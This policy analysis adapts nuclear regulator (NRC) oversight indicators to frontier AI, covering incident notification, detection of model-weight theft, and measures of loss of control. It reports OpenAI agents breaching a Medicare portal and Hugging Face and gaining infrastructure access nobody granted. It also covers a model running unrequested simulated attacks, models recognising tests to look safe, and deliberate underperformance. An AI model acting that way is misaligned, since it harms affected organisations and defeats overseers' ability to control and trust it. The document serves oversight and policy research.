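On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He added that the company had since learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

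Waiting for facts is reasonable, since a vague or mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time. The reactor rule addresses this by requiring operators only to classify the event against an agreed list, which OpenAI did not have. Operators can classify an event long before they understand its cause.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Alarms now alert staff when a model uses the internet in ways it should not during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon saying these alarms had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That would be a large improvement, but it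 is only one case, and the 48 hours could have started at the hack or when it was discovered.

OpenAI also said it would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government was considering. The government has since been preparing AI safety legislation for 2027. The November documents suggest that the government also needs to fix its own procedures. Services Australia first rated the incident low-impact. The agency had not contacted the AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when a minister's aide asked whether it had. Its security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

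### Deadlines in AI law

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for laboratory staff, summarises the reporting deadlines for developers. California's SB 53 sets two, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets four, and New York's RAISE Act adds another from 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Incident | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | Any declared emergency | 15 minutes |
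| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents, under a law otherwise much like SB 53 | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
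| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as death or injury from loss of control, a catastrophic risk that materialises, access to model weights that leads to death or injury, or a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls. A developer that fails to report one can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The EU code also requires follow-up reports at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

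The Medicare breach probably falls outside SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the agent got around the website's controls, not OpenAI's. It might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, but Australian officials called its impact low. If the deadlines had applied and had run from 12 August, OpenAI's email would have been 26 days late under a 72-hour limit, 24 under a five-day limit and 14 under a 15-day limit.

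The longest AI deadline is 1,440 times the NRC's 15-minute limit, but the ratio exaggerates the difference. Residents near a reactor may have to take shelter within the hour, whereas a report to a regulator about a past incident mainly helps people learn from it. The 24-hour limit is a fairer comparison for notifying the public, and it is still 96 times as long. The NRC's limit is based on an estimate of how fast an accident could develop, even if that estimate is now out of date. A similar estimate for AI would start from how quickly an agent could do more damage or somebody else could use the same flaw. For many cyber incidents, that is probably hours.

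The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. SB 53's clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that rarely checks its logs can take months and still report on time. A reactor operator's clock starts when signs of the emergency become available to its staff, whether or not they notice them. The NRC's wording, applied to AI, would start the clock at the first alert from a monitor. OpenAI's targets for public disclosure have a weaker starting point, because the company decides which incidents are ready for disclosure. According to press reports that an Australian official quoted in September, it aims to publish those within six business days, and incidents that need minor investigation within 12.

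SB 53 reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and reports under the code go to the European AI Office. For an imminent danger, SB 53 names police or public safety agencies. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, none of these rules requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered, though other laws may. A developer could have met every deadline in the table while Services Australia's portal stayed open.

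### Who would respond, and who has practised

A reactor has a known location, so the authorities who must respond to an accident are known in advance, but an AI agent with internet access can cause harm anywhere. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. In each incident, the first offsite responder was whoever ran the affected system, and many of these operators had probably never planned for such a call.

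National governments could at least name one contact each. In the Medicare case, that could have been the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. Services Australia contacted it on 15 September, and it then helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team. A single contact would have been faster than a public inbox and could have identified the right people at the affected agency. AI safety institutes are less obvious candidates because their expertise is in the models, and the first task is usually to secure a system.

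Governments have begun to hold drills. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with companies, in which participants talked through their response to a scenario. Such exercises help people find gaps in their plans, but they don't produce a success rate that can be compared from quarter to quarter. Developers may hold their own drills privately, but Kodama and Chen's summary of SB 53 and the EU code mentions no duty to hold them or publish the results.

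### Four figures to report

Developers could report four figures each quarter.

| Figure | Calculation | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Hours from the agent's first unauthorized action to the first alert or the first employee to notice | An auditor with access to the logs |
| Time to notify | Hours from detection until the affected organisation confirms receipt | The affected organisation |
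| Drills passed | Timely and accurate classifications, notifications and recommendations ÷ all opportunities, over eight quarters | An observer at the drill |
| Staff taking part | Key staff who took part in a drill or real incident in eight quarters ÷ all key staff | An inspector with the staff list |

For the first two, companies should publish the median and the longest time. If a company detects nine incidents within an hour and a tenth after 54 days, its median is at most an hour and its mean is about 130 hours. A reader couldn't tell from either number that one incident went undetected for nearly two months.

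Developers that look harder for incidents score worse on time to detect, as they do on the count of unauthorized actions, because a search of old logs like OpenAI's finds old incidents that lengthen the reported times. Developers should therefore list incidents found in retrospective reviews separately. Regulators could also measure detection time with the planted test cases described under mitigating systems, since staff know exactly when each test began.

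Time to notify avoids most of these difficulties. The clock starts at a recorded moment and stops when somebody outside the company confirms that the message has arrived. Requiring confirmation would discourage developers from sending a warning to a general inbox and treating that as enough. Unlike reactor operators, some developers also have many real events to measure. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, which is close to the 120 opportunities, mostly rehearsals, that a reactor gets over two years. Many of OpenAI's cases came from a single review of past activity, though, so their times may not be typical.

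A regulator could start by measuring the share of notifications made within 72 hours, a limit New York lawmakers have already chosen for reports, and set the white threshold at 90%. Both numbers are judgements, and the 90% comes from an indicator with weak statistics, but a regulator using them would still have caught the Medicare delay.

### What a drill should rehearse

There is no agreement on what an AI emergency drill should contain. If one company rehearsed an agent escaping from a test and another rehearsed the theft of a model, their pass rates would measure different things.

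The NRC faced a similar problem because plants ran many kinds of drills. Staff rejected an indicator for the share of drill objectives met because plants set different objectives and judged them differently. They also rejected a count of training sessions because attending one doesn't show that a person can do the job. They accepted many kinds of drills, as long as operators formally assessed and documented them, but scored only the three tasks that every serious emergency requires. Several plants had to change their programmes considerably to qualify.

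The same three tasks apply to AI incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's staff needed to decide how serious the breach was, tell Services Australia, and recommend an action such as taking the portal offline. Drills could use different scenarios while assessors score the same three tasks. Some drills should also require staff to work without the company's own models. OpenAI uses its models to help review past incidents, and in an emergency those models might be under suspicion.

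Classification is harder to copy. An assessor can't judge whether a classification is accurate without an agreed scale, and AI has no equivalent of a reactor's emergency action levels. The categories in SB 53 and the EU code mostly describe harm that has already happened, whereas a reactor's action levels include instrument readings that come before any harm to the public. AI action levels might include an agent logging in to an outside system without permission, an agent disabling a monitor, or an unexplained transfer of a very large file. Until developers and governments agree on such a list, assessors can score drills only on whether staff notified the right people quickly and gave them useful advice.

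### Measurable now

Emergency preparedness can already be measured by how long developers take to notify affected organisations of incidents. Companies that have had incidents have the dates, and the number of incidents is the denominator. Existing law suggests a threshold, and each notified organisation can check the developer's figure against its own records. Drill results and staff participation could be measured too once developers define their key staff and hold documented drills.

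Inspectors would have to check what these figures leave out. They could watch drills, as the NRC's inspectors do, and make unannounced calls to the numbers on a developer's contact list to see whether anyone answers.

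## Security: detecting the theft of a model

The security cornerstone covers theft and sabotage at reactors. Its methods for preventing theft carry over to AI better than its methods for detecting it. Stolen nuclear material is missing from its recorded location, but when someone copies a model's weights, the developer still has them and the model runs as before, so there may be nothing to notice. The developer can warn others about an incident only if it knows one has happened.

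### The attacker a plant must defeat

Reactor security rules start from the design-basis threat, a description of the attackers that every plant must be able to defeat. The NRC revised its list of the attackers' capabilities after 11 September 2001, according to its *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process*. The threat includes insiders, who already have permission to be on the site. Each operator plans its defence around the target sets it identifies, which are the equipment it must protect to prevent core damage or sabotage of spent fuel.

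Analysts can use plant models to estimate how often a pump will fail, but not how often terrorists will attack. The NRC therefore specifies an attacker and assesses whether the plant's defenses would stop that attacker.

### Three indicators, reduced to one

The cornerstone began with three indicators, which NEI defined in an earlier edition of its reporting guideline.

| Indicator | What operators reported | White | Yellow |
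|---|---|---|---|
| Security equipment | Hours that guards stood in for faulty alarms and cameras at the plant's perimeter, adjusted for the size of the site | One threshold | None |
| Personnel screening | Serious failures of the programme that vets staff, over four quarters | Above 2 | Above 5 |
| Fitness for duty | Serious failures of drug testing and behaviour monitoring, over four quarters | Above 2 | Above 5 |

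The equipment indicator averages two figures, one for alarms and one for cameras:

figure = guard hours in the last four quarters ÷ (size factor × 8,760)

The size factor is 1 for a site with up to 20 alarm zones or 30 cameras and rises in proportion above that. NEI's example is a site with 21 alarm zones and 36 cameras. Guards covered for faulty alarms for 306 hours, which gives 306 ÷ (1.05 × 8,760), or 0.033, and for faulty cameras for 260 hours, which gives 0.025. The indicator is the average of the two, about 0.03. Hours count only once a guard takes up the post, so a broken alarm that nobody has noticed does not raise the indicator.

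The two staff indicators counted only failures of the programme, so if a random drug test caught a contractor and the operator responded properly, the event did not count. This rule suits AI developers. A company that catches an employee breaking security rules shouldn't score worse than one that never looks for violations, but a company that grants access before completing its checks should score worse.

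The NRC dropped both staff indicators in 2007 because its expanded inspections covered the same things. It kept the equipment indicator, which inspections also cover, because that indicator encourages good practice. NRC staff set the indicator's threshold by professional judgement. They gave it no yellow or red band because they found no risk basis for deciding how much equipment downtime should close a plant.

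### Mock attacks

Since 1991 the NRC has used force-on-force exercises to test whether guards could stop an attack, which these indicators don't measure. In each exercise, a mock adversary force tries to reach a plant's target sets. The law now requires these exercises at least every three years. According to the NRC, inspectors judged each exercise effective, ineffective or indeterminate, and an ineffective one led to a graded finding.

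The NRC must also report the results to Congress every year, in classified and unclassified versions, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The trade magazine POWER reported that defenders failed to protect their targets in one of 23 exercises in 2014. In 2023 the NRC carried out 184 security inspections, 18 of them force-on-force, according to Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024).

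One failure in 23 is a rate of 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 22%. A single plant is tested only once every three years, so it would take decades to produce a meaningful failure rate. The NRC sensibly treats each exercise as an inspection instead of turning the results into an indicator.

Nuclear News reported that, under the security overhaul of April 2026, operators will run these mock-attack exercises once the NRC-led ones end in 2028, and the NRC will observe. Staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. For the current three-year cycle, the commissioners approved one exercise per inspection instead of the two that staff had proposed. Operators may also write the attack scenario, but the NRC still chooses the target sets, attack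 routes and attackers' capabilities, and it reviews the result.

The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) argues that the wider changes keep the goals of security inspection while using about half the resources. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) says the changes weaken an independent test. Exercises will continue, so the dispute is about who controls them. The critics' concern is reasonable, because an operator that runs its own exercise has an interest in passing it, and an observer sees only what the exercise includes. This problem would be smaller if the NRC continues to choose the targets and routes after the transition.

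The staff also proposed dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which they thought encouraged a win-or-lose mentality, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The commissioners agreed to describe outcomes in terms of overall readiness and the correction of weaknesses. Guards may learn more from exercises without these labels, but outsiders will find it harder to compare results from year to year.

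### What the public may see

The NRC originally published its security results along with its other results. People who helped design the programme had considered whether publication would help saboteurs and concluded that it would not. Staff reconsidered the question after the 2001 attacks and reached the same conclusion, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2008).

The commissioners decided otherwise, and in September 2004 the NRC (2004) announced that security results would no longer be public. Replying to criticism, it argued that terrorists could use even colour-coded findings to identify plants with weaknesses. The agency also began to assess security separately from the other six cornerstones. Its staff later noted that this separation could limit how the agency responded to a plant with problems in both security and the other cornerstones.

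The NRC returned security to the common Action Matrix on 1 July 2012. Under the scheme it announced, the public sees green for issues of very low significance and blue for anything worse, whether the actual colour is white, yellow or red. The next update covered 11 reactors with unresolved security findings that the public matrix had not shown before. The public can now tell that a plant has a security problem, but not what the problem is or how serious it is.

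### A missing quantity and a perfect copy

The security cornerstone also covers material control and accounting. Operators record the quantity and location of their enriched uranium and plutonium, and take physical inventories. If an inventory comes up short, the operator knows that material may have been stolen or lost, or that a record may be wrong.

Accounting for nuclear material works only if somebody checks it. In 1988 the NRC switched from routine inspections of plants' accounting to inspections only as needed. After an operator lost two fuel rods, the agency started a new round of inspections in 2004 and later added accounting to the cornerstone. In April 2026 the commissioners returned to inspecting as needed, with set criteria tied to how a plant handles its nuclear material.

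An inventory of model weights would not reveal a theft, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place. Similarly, Services Australia still had all its data after the Medicare breach and learned of the copying only when OpenAI told it.

Developers should keep a register of every authorised copy of their weights, including copies of retired models that are still dangerous. They could then search the company's network for unregistered copies, such as one that an employee has moved to a laptop, though this would not find copies that have left the network.

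### How leaks come to light

Two well-known leaks became public because somebody posted the weights online. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared with approved researchers, appeared online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a model circulating online was a version of one of its own models that a customer's employee had leaked.

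People who publish a stolen model reveal the theft themselves. A government or a competitor that wants to use the model has good reason to keep the theft secret, and it can run the copy on its own machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used. Known leaks are therefore a poor sample of all thefts, and probably leave out the most damaging ones.

### Why zero thefts proves little

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of losing its weights to theft in a given year and would detect a theft 20% of the time. If it reports no thefts, the chance that its weights were stolen falls only from 10% to about 8%. If it would detect a theft 95% of the time, the same report lowers the chance to about 0.6%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a report of zero thefts is hard to interpret without the detection rate, since a developer with no way to detect theft would also report zero.

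Reading a random sample of sessions helps with unauthorized actions but would not give that rate, because the company may have only one theft in its history, and one is enough to lose the model.

The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting a theft doesn't help either, since a developer can't report a theft it doesn't know about.

A regulator could at least avoid discouraging developers from looking for thefts, as the NRC has tried to do with reactor operators. According to Morgan Lewis, the NRC decided in early 2026 that white findings that operators themselves identify will no longer count in the Action Matrix, although inspectors will still follow them up. A regulator could be similarly lenient with a developer that reports a theft, but it should not excuse the security failure that allowed the theft.

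### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also imitate a model without stealing its weights. The competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The imitation usually reproduces only part of what the original can do.

Distillation is much easier to detect because every question passes through the developer's servers, which record the account, the time and the model's answer. A careful competitor can spread its questions over many accounts so that each looks like an ordinary customer, but the accounts may still share payment details, timing or unusual patterns of questions. Developers could report how many accounts they closed for distillation and what share of their traffic those accounts had sent. The count would rise with better detection as well as with more distillation.

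Distillation and theft should have separate indicators. A developer might detect many cases of distillation and no thefts, and a combined count would suggest that it was good at detecting both. The most dangerous models may also be ones the public can't use. Outsiders can't distil those, so theft is the only way to get them. Delaney and colleagues expect the gap between internal and public models to widen if companies hold back models that would help their competitors' research.

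### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, comes closest to giving AI developers a design-basis threat. It grades security by the strongest attack a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| 3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
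| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The NRC specifies the attacker that every American reactor must be able to defeat, known as the design-basis threat, whereas AI developers mostly choose which attackers to defend against. Delaney and colleagues quote a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic stated that sophisticated insiders were out of scope for its security standard at the time, because defending against them would require more investment than it had yet made. A reactor operator could not decide on its own to exclude part of the design-basis threat.

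A security level would make a poor quarterly indicator because it might not change for years. A company's claim to have reached a level also needs evidence. The best test of level 4 would be an attack by people with the skills of a state hacking organisation, and few private testers have those skills. Government penetration testers, who try to break into systems with the owner's permission, are probably the closest substitute.

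### What developers could measure

Delaney and colleagues propose indicators of insider risk that cover whether an insider has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. For opportunity, they suggest approximate counts of the employees and contractors at each level of access, with separate counts for those who can reach the weights and those who can use versions with fewer safety filters. For motive, they suggest descriptions of background checks, records of security violations and, where employment and privacy law allows, the number of people flagged as possible risks. They also want penetration tests that assume an insider is working with a foreign intelligence service.

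Some of these can become rates. The table below combines them with the outbound data that a theft over the network would produce.

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Excess access | People who can copy the weights but don't need to ÷ all people who can copy them | Misses an attacker who steals a login from someone who does need access |
| Incomplete vetting | People given access before their checks were complete ÷ all people given access | Misses an insider who passes every check |
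| Outbound data | Highest daily volume leaving the machines that hold the weights × 100 ÷ a fixed limit | Misses a copy that someone carries out on a disk |
| Simulated thefts | Attempts stopped before the file got out ÷ all attempts | Shows only how the defences perform against thieves like the testers |

The number of people with access matters more for weights than for most reactor equipment. The NRC considers it unlikely that a single insider could cause a release of radioactive material, though the consequences could be severe. The insider would have to defeat several layers of protection, while someone who can copy the weights may need to get past only one or two. A rule that two people must approve every copy would add a layer, and developers could report how often staff bypassed it. When developers count who has access to the weights, they should include AI agents, since these may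 become insiders too.

Monitoring outbound data can help detect theft because weights are large. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy them in just over two hours. If the company sends out 500 terabytes a day, the theft would add 0.2% to the total, too little to notice. But if the machines that hold the weights normally send only 20 gigabytes a day, the theft would raise their traffic about fiftyfold.

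The developer could then limit those machines to 50 gigabytes a day. A thief who used all the spare capacity would need 33 days, which would give the developer time to notice. The calculation in the table follows the barrier integrity formula. But a slow theft, like a slow reactor leak, can stay below any threshold, so the limit has to be low enough that such a theft would take months.

A count of zero thefts means little unless the detection rate is known, and simulated thefts could help estimate that rate. Testers would try to remove a dummy file of the same size as the weights, by various routes and without warning the security team. Such a test needs no mock armed force, unlike a mock attack on a reactor, and could take place every week. If the defences stopped 19 of 20 attempts in a quarter, the rate would be 95%, with a confidence interval of about 75% to nearly 100%. A company that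 tested this often would have 160 attempts after two years, enough to spot a large decline in the rate.

The result would still depend on who chose the methods. The NRC's arrangement for the current cycle is a reasonable model for dividing the work. An outside body would choose the target and the route, and the developer's staff would run the test. Outsiders should also carry out some attempts themselves, and every test should end in a plain verdict, which the NRC is giving up.

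### Who would check

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), also from RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied seven American programmes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that effective programmes combine four elements: an organisation with the authority and expertise to lead, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance, and means of enforcement. Programmes were less effective when one of these elements was weak.

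They then compared four approaches for AI.

| Approach | Likely level of security | Main ways to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | Audits, in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports, government penetration tests |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Medium | Third-party audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Third-party audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports |
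| Self-regulation with government help | Low | No common system |

These ratings are judgements about programmes that do not yet exist, and the strictest approach also scores worst on the burden it places on industry. But none of the approaches relies on counting thefts. Incident reports would include any thefts that developers discover, while the other checks assess whether the defences are in place and work. The figures in the table above would also fit well in quarterly risk reports.

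Developers might object that publishing such figures would help thieves. Delaney and colleagues partly agree, and recommend sending information about insider threats to regulators in a confidential annex, separate from the report on AI misbehaviour. Details such as which teams have access or which routes the monitors miss should stay private. The case for hiding summary results is weaker, because NRC staff twice judged such results safe to publish.

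The NRC's green and blue labels offer a compromise. The regulator would see every figure, and the public would see only whether a developer had met its thresholds. A thief could still use a blue label to identify which of several similar models was easiest to steal. The regulator could reduce this risk by delaying publication until the developer had fixed the problem or a deadline had passed.

### Two verdicts

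Theft itself has no routine indicator. Developers can count the thefts they discover, but they can't estimate how many they missed, and inspectors can't check the count.

Security practice can be partly measured. Developers should already have most of the data on access, vetting and outbound traffic, and could start simulated thefts soon. Any thresholds would rest on judgement, as with the NRC's equipment indicator, because nobody knows how much a given rate of excess access adds to the chance of theft. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals on insider threats go beyond what companies currently report. Inspectors would have to assess what these measures miss, especially by attempting thefts through routes the developer had not thought to test.

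## Loss of control: precursors, probabilities and inspection

Model thefts are hard to count because developers may not notice them, while loss of control has no known lasting cases to count. The NRC has a similar difficulty with core damage, which no American power reactor has suffered since Three Mile Island in 1979, so its staff estimate how close real events came to an accident.

### Scoring near misses at reactors

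Core damage frequency is a forecast from a model of the plant. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme applies the same kind of model to events that have already happened. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to a 1978 review of the agency's main reactor risk study, which recommended analysing possible precursors as they appeared, and to an inquiry into Three Mile Island, which called for a systematic study of operating experience.

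If something disrupted the plant's operation, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the disruption would have led to core damage given the equipment that had failed. If equipment was faulty but nothing disrupted operation, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storm cuts a plant's outside power. The emergency generators fail to supply power 1 time in 200, the pumps that need no electricity fail 1 time in 20, and the crew fails to restore power in time 1 time in 10. Multiplying these probabilities gives the storm a score of 1 in 40,000. If one generator was out for maintenance, the chance of having no emergency power might be 1 in 20, and the same storm would score 1 in 4,000. The score for a fault without an upset depends on how long the fault lasts. A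 fault that raises core damage frequency by 2 in 100,000 a year and lasts 94 days scores about 5 in a million.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets the threshold for a precursor at 1 in a million. An event at 1 in 10,000 is an "important" precursor, and one at 1 in 1,000 is a "significant" precursor, which the agency reports to Congress. The threshold for upsets is higher at some plants, so that ordinary scrams don't count. In March 2024, for example, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana led to an automatic scram. Staff scored it at 6 in a million, but Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million, so it was not a precursor.

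Operators must report events that meet set criteria, and a contractor screens the reports against a fixed list of questions. In 2024 there were 165 reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Of these, 24 went to analysts, who found nine precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding for which the operator had filed no report.

From 2015 to 2024 the programme identified 74 precursors. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of precursors is a poor guide to how much risk there was. About half of the 74 came from inspection findings rated worse than green. The rest came from separate analyses, which can score an event even when the operator did nothing wrong.

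The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list is the damaged vessel head at Davis-Besse, which scored 6 in 1,000. The programme could rate it only after workers had found the cavity. Precursor analysis measures how serious a known event was and can't detect events that nobody has found.

### What the calculation would need for AI

Analysts would need a definite end state to score an AI incident this way. Engineers can define core damage by temperature, but loss of control can be partial. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing, but it could contain them once it found out. One analyst might call that a temporary loss of control, and another a failure of monitoring.

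Analysts would also need to know the steps between an incident and the end state, and the probability of each. For the Hugging Face attack, suppose a lasting loss of control required three more steps: the agents copy themselves to machines that OpenAI doesn't control, nobody finds the copies in time, and the copies keep running despite efforts to shut them down. An analyst who gives each step a 1% chance would score the attack at 1 in a million, the bottom of the NRC's precursor range. An analyst who gives each step a 30% chance would score it at 27 in 1,000, more than four times the score for Davis-Besse. AI has no equivalent of the nuclear industry's failure data to show which analyst is closer.

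Attempts to apply probabilistic risk assessment to AI have been limited by unreliable estimates. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, looked at industries that set explicit limits on risk. American aviation regulators say that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 from a nuclear plant is unacceptable. Koessler et al. thought such limits more principled than thresholds based on what a model can do, but judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They advised companies to set risk limits, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also warned that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

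Later work has not clearly closed the gap. The expert surveys that Campos and colleagues suggested would produce an estimate but not a record of failures.

A regulator could still copy the screening stage, which needs no probabilities. It could ask whether an agent obtained credentials or computing power that nobody gave it, kept going after an instruction to stop, disabled a monitor, copied model weights, or worked with other agents on something unauthorized. Any incident with one of these features would get a full review, which would record which safeguards were still working at the end. This would rank incidents roughly by seriousness, though it couldn't show that any of them had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe.

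### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead divide the problem into means, motive and opportunity, all of which a model needs to cause serious harm on its own initiative. Means are the skills to cause the harm and to do so covertly. Motive is an inclination to cause harm. Opportunity is a chance to act undetected, given the model's permissions and the safeguards around it. If a developer could show that any one of the three was reliably absent, it would have a good argument that the model is safe.

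The probabilities of capability, motive and opportunity cannot simply be multiplied, because the three are not independent. A more capable model can find opportunities that its developers missed and may be better at hiding a motive.

Each has at least one measure that a developer could report.

| Factor | Possible measure | From normal operation? | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Score on a capability benchmark | No | Mostly described in words |
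| Motive | Dishonest answers ÷ all answers on an honesty test | No | Below 1 in 2 at xAI |
| Opportunity | Agent-hours with permission to change critical systems ÷ all agent-hours | Yes | None |

Capability scores are the easiest indicators to collect, but they rise as models improve, and companies want them to rise. A reactor indicator can go back to green after repairs, whereas a model family that has crossed a capability threshold will almost never fall back below it. Crossing the threshold can trigger stronger safeguards once, but the score doesn't measure how well they work from quarter to quarter.

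Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a lack of means to fail first as models improve. In April 2026 they recommended harder tests, such as the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, because the best models were increasingly saturating traditional ones. In September, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated. A model may also underperform on purpose, which would make its means look smaller than they are.

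### Honesty scores

The clearest published number for motive is xAI's. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared the safety frameworks that five developers had in force in 2025. xAI's framework set a numerical limit for loss of control, requiring its models to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK. This benchmark compares what a model states under pressure to lie with what it states when asked neutrally.

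The limit does well on some of the five questions because it has a count, a denominator and a threshold, and outsiders with access to the model could repeat the test. But a model that lied under pressure in 49% of cases would pass. The institute also found that xAI had not tied the limit to any threat scenario or safeguard, so the framework has no set response when a model fails. No one knows how lying on a benchmark relates to resisting shutdown, and a model could answer every question honestly and still take unwanted actions.

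Other evidence about motive is more direct. Delaney and colleagues suggest "honeypot" tests, in which a model appears to have an unmonitored chance to act against its developer. They also suggest logging worrying behaviour in internal use, with a deliberately low bar for inclusion. This log would overlap with the count of unauthorized actions and share its weaknesses.

### Unrequested attacks in simulation

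In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of whether agents would attack systems outside their task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so the public version should be harder to use this way.

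The rate for Astra is more than four times the rate for Sol, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance even if the samples were small. With 48 runs of each model, for example, 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol would give those percentages. The 95% confidence intervals would be wide, about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol, but if the models had the same true rate, a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time.

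It is less clear what changed between the models, because the figures count only completed attacks. Astra may have attempted more attacks than Sol, succeeded more often, or both. The results would look about the same if both models had attempted attacks in 35% of runs, with Sol succeeding in 18% of its attempts and Astra in 83%. Astra would then be more skilled but no more inclined to attack. Separate rates for attempts and successes would settle this. The increase matters for safety either way, but the fixes differ. Better training might reduce the attempts, while only stronger barriers would stop a skilled agent that still makes them.

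### When a model recognises a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real work. If a model can tell that it is in a test, and behaves well whenever it can, then:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real sessions, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will record misbehaviour in only 2% of test sessions. If they recorded 10% for its predecessor, the developer may announce a large improvement when only the model's ability to spot tests has improved.

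The 29.2% could also overstate what Astra would do outside a simulation, because a model that recognises a simulation may attack more freely when nothing real is at stake. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, accept that misbehaviour in controlled tests may not carry over to deployment, but still think it is worth preparing for. The attack on Hugging Face, a real company, supports their view.

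Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report how well a model can tell tests from real use. Publishing that figure beside each behaviour score would help readers discount a good result. It wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model could recognise the awareness test as a test and deliberately do badly on it.

### Permissions

Opportunity is the most promising basis of the three for a routine indicator, because permissions exist in normal operation and the developer sets them. A company could report the share of agent-hours in which an agent could change the training systems, the monitors or the model weights. Delaney and colleagues also suggest reporting how much AI-written code goes into production without human review, and whether models can increase their own access.

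An auditor could check these figures against the company's access records, but those records show only the access that staff granted. They would not have listed the access to OpenAI's own infrastructure that its agents gained during the Hugging Face incident, so auditors would have to compare granted access with the access that agents used.

A threshold would also be hard to maintain. Agents that automate research need wide access to code, computing power and training systems, so companies have a commercial reason to keep raising it. Delaney and colleagues think that arguments from opportunity become much harder to defend once models exceed human skill in software engineering and cybersecurity, because such models may find weaknesses in the systems meant to contain them. They expect developers to have to rely mostly on motive in the long run, the factor that current tests measure worst.

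Pistillo and colleagues argue that government agencies should treat AI models as they treat human insiders, with continuous vetting and a set procedure for withdrawing access. Many American insider-threat rules define an insider as a person, so they may not cover an AI model on a classified network. The comparison is useful for deciding who gets access, but human insiders usually go wrong one at a time, whereas thousands of copies of a model share the same flaws.

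### Trends in a system that keeps changing

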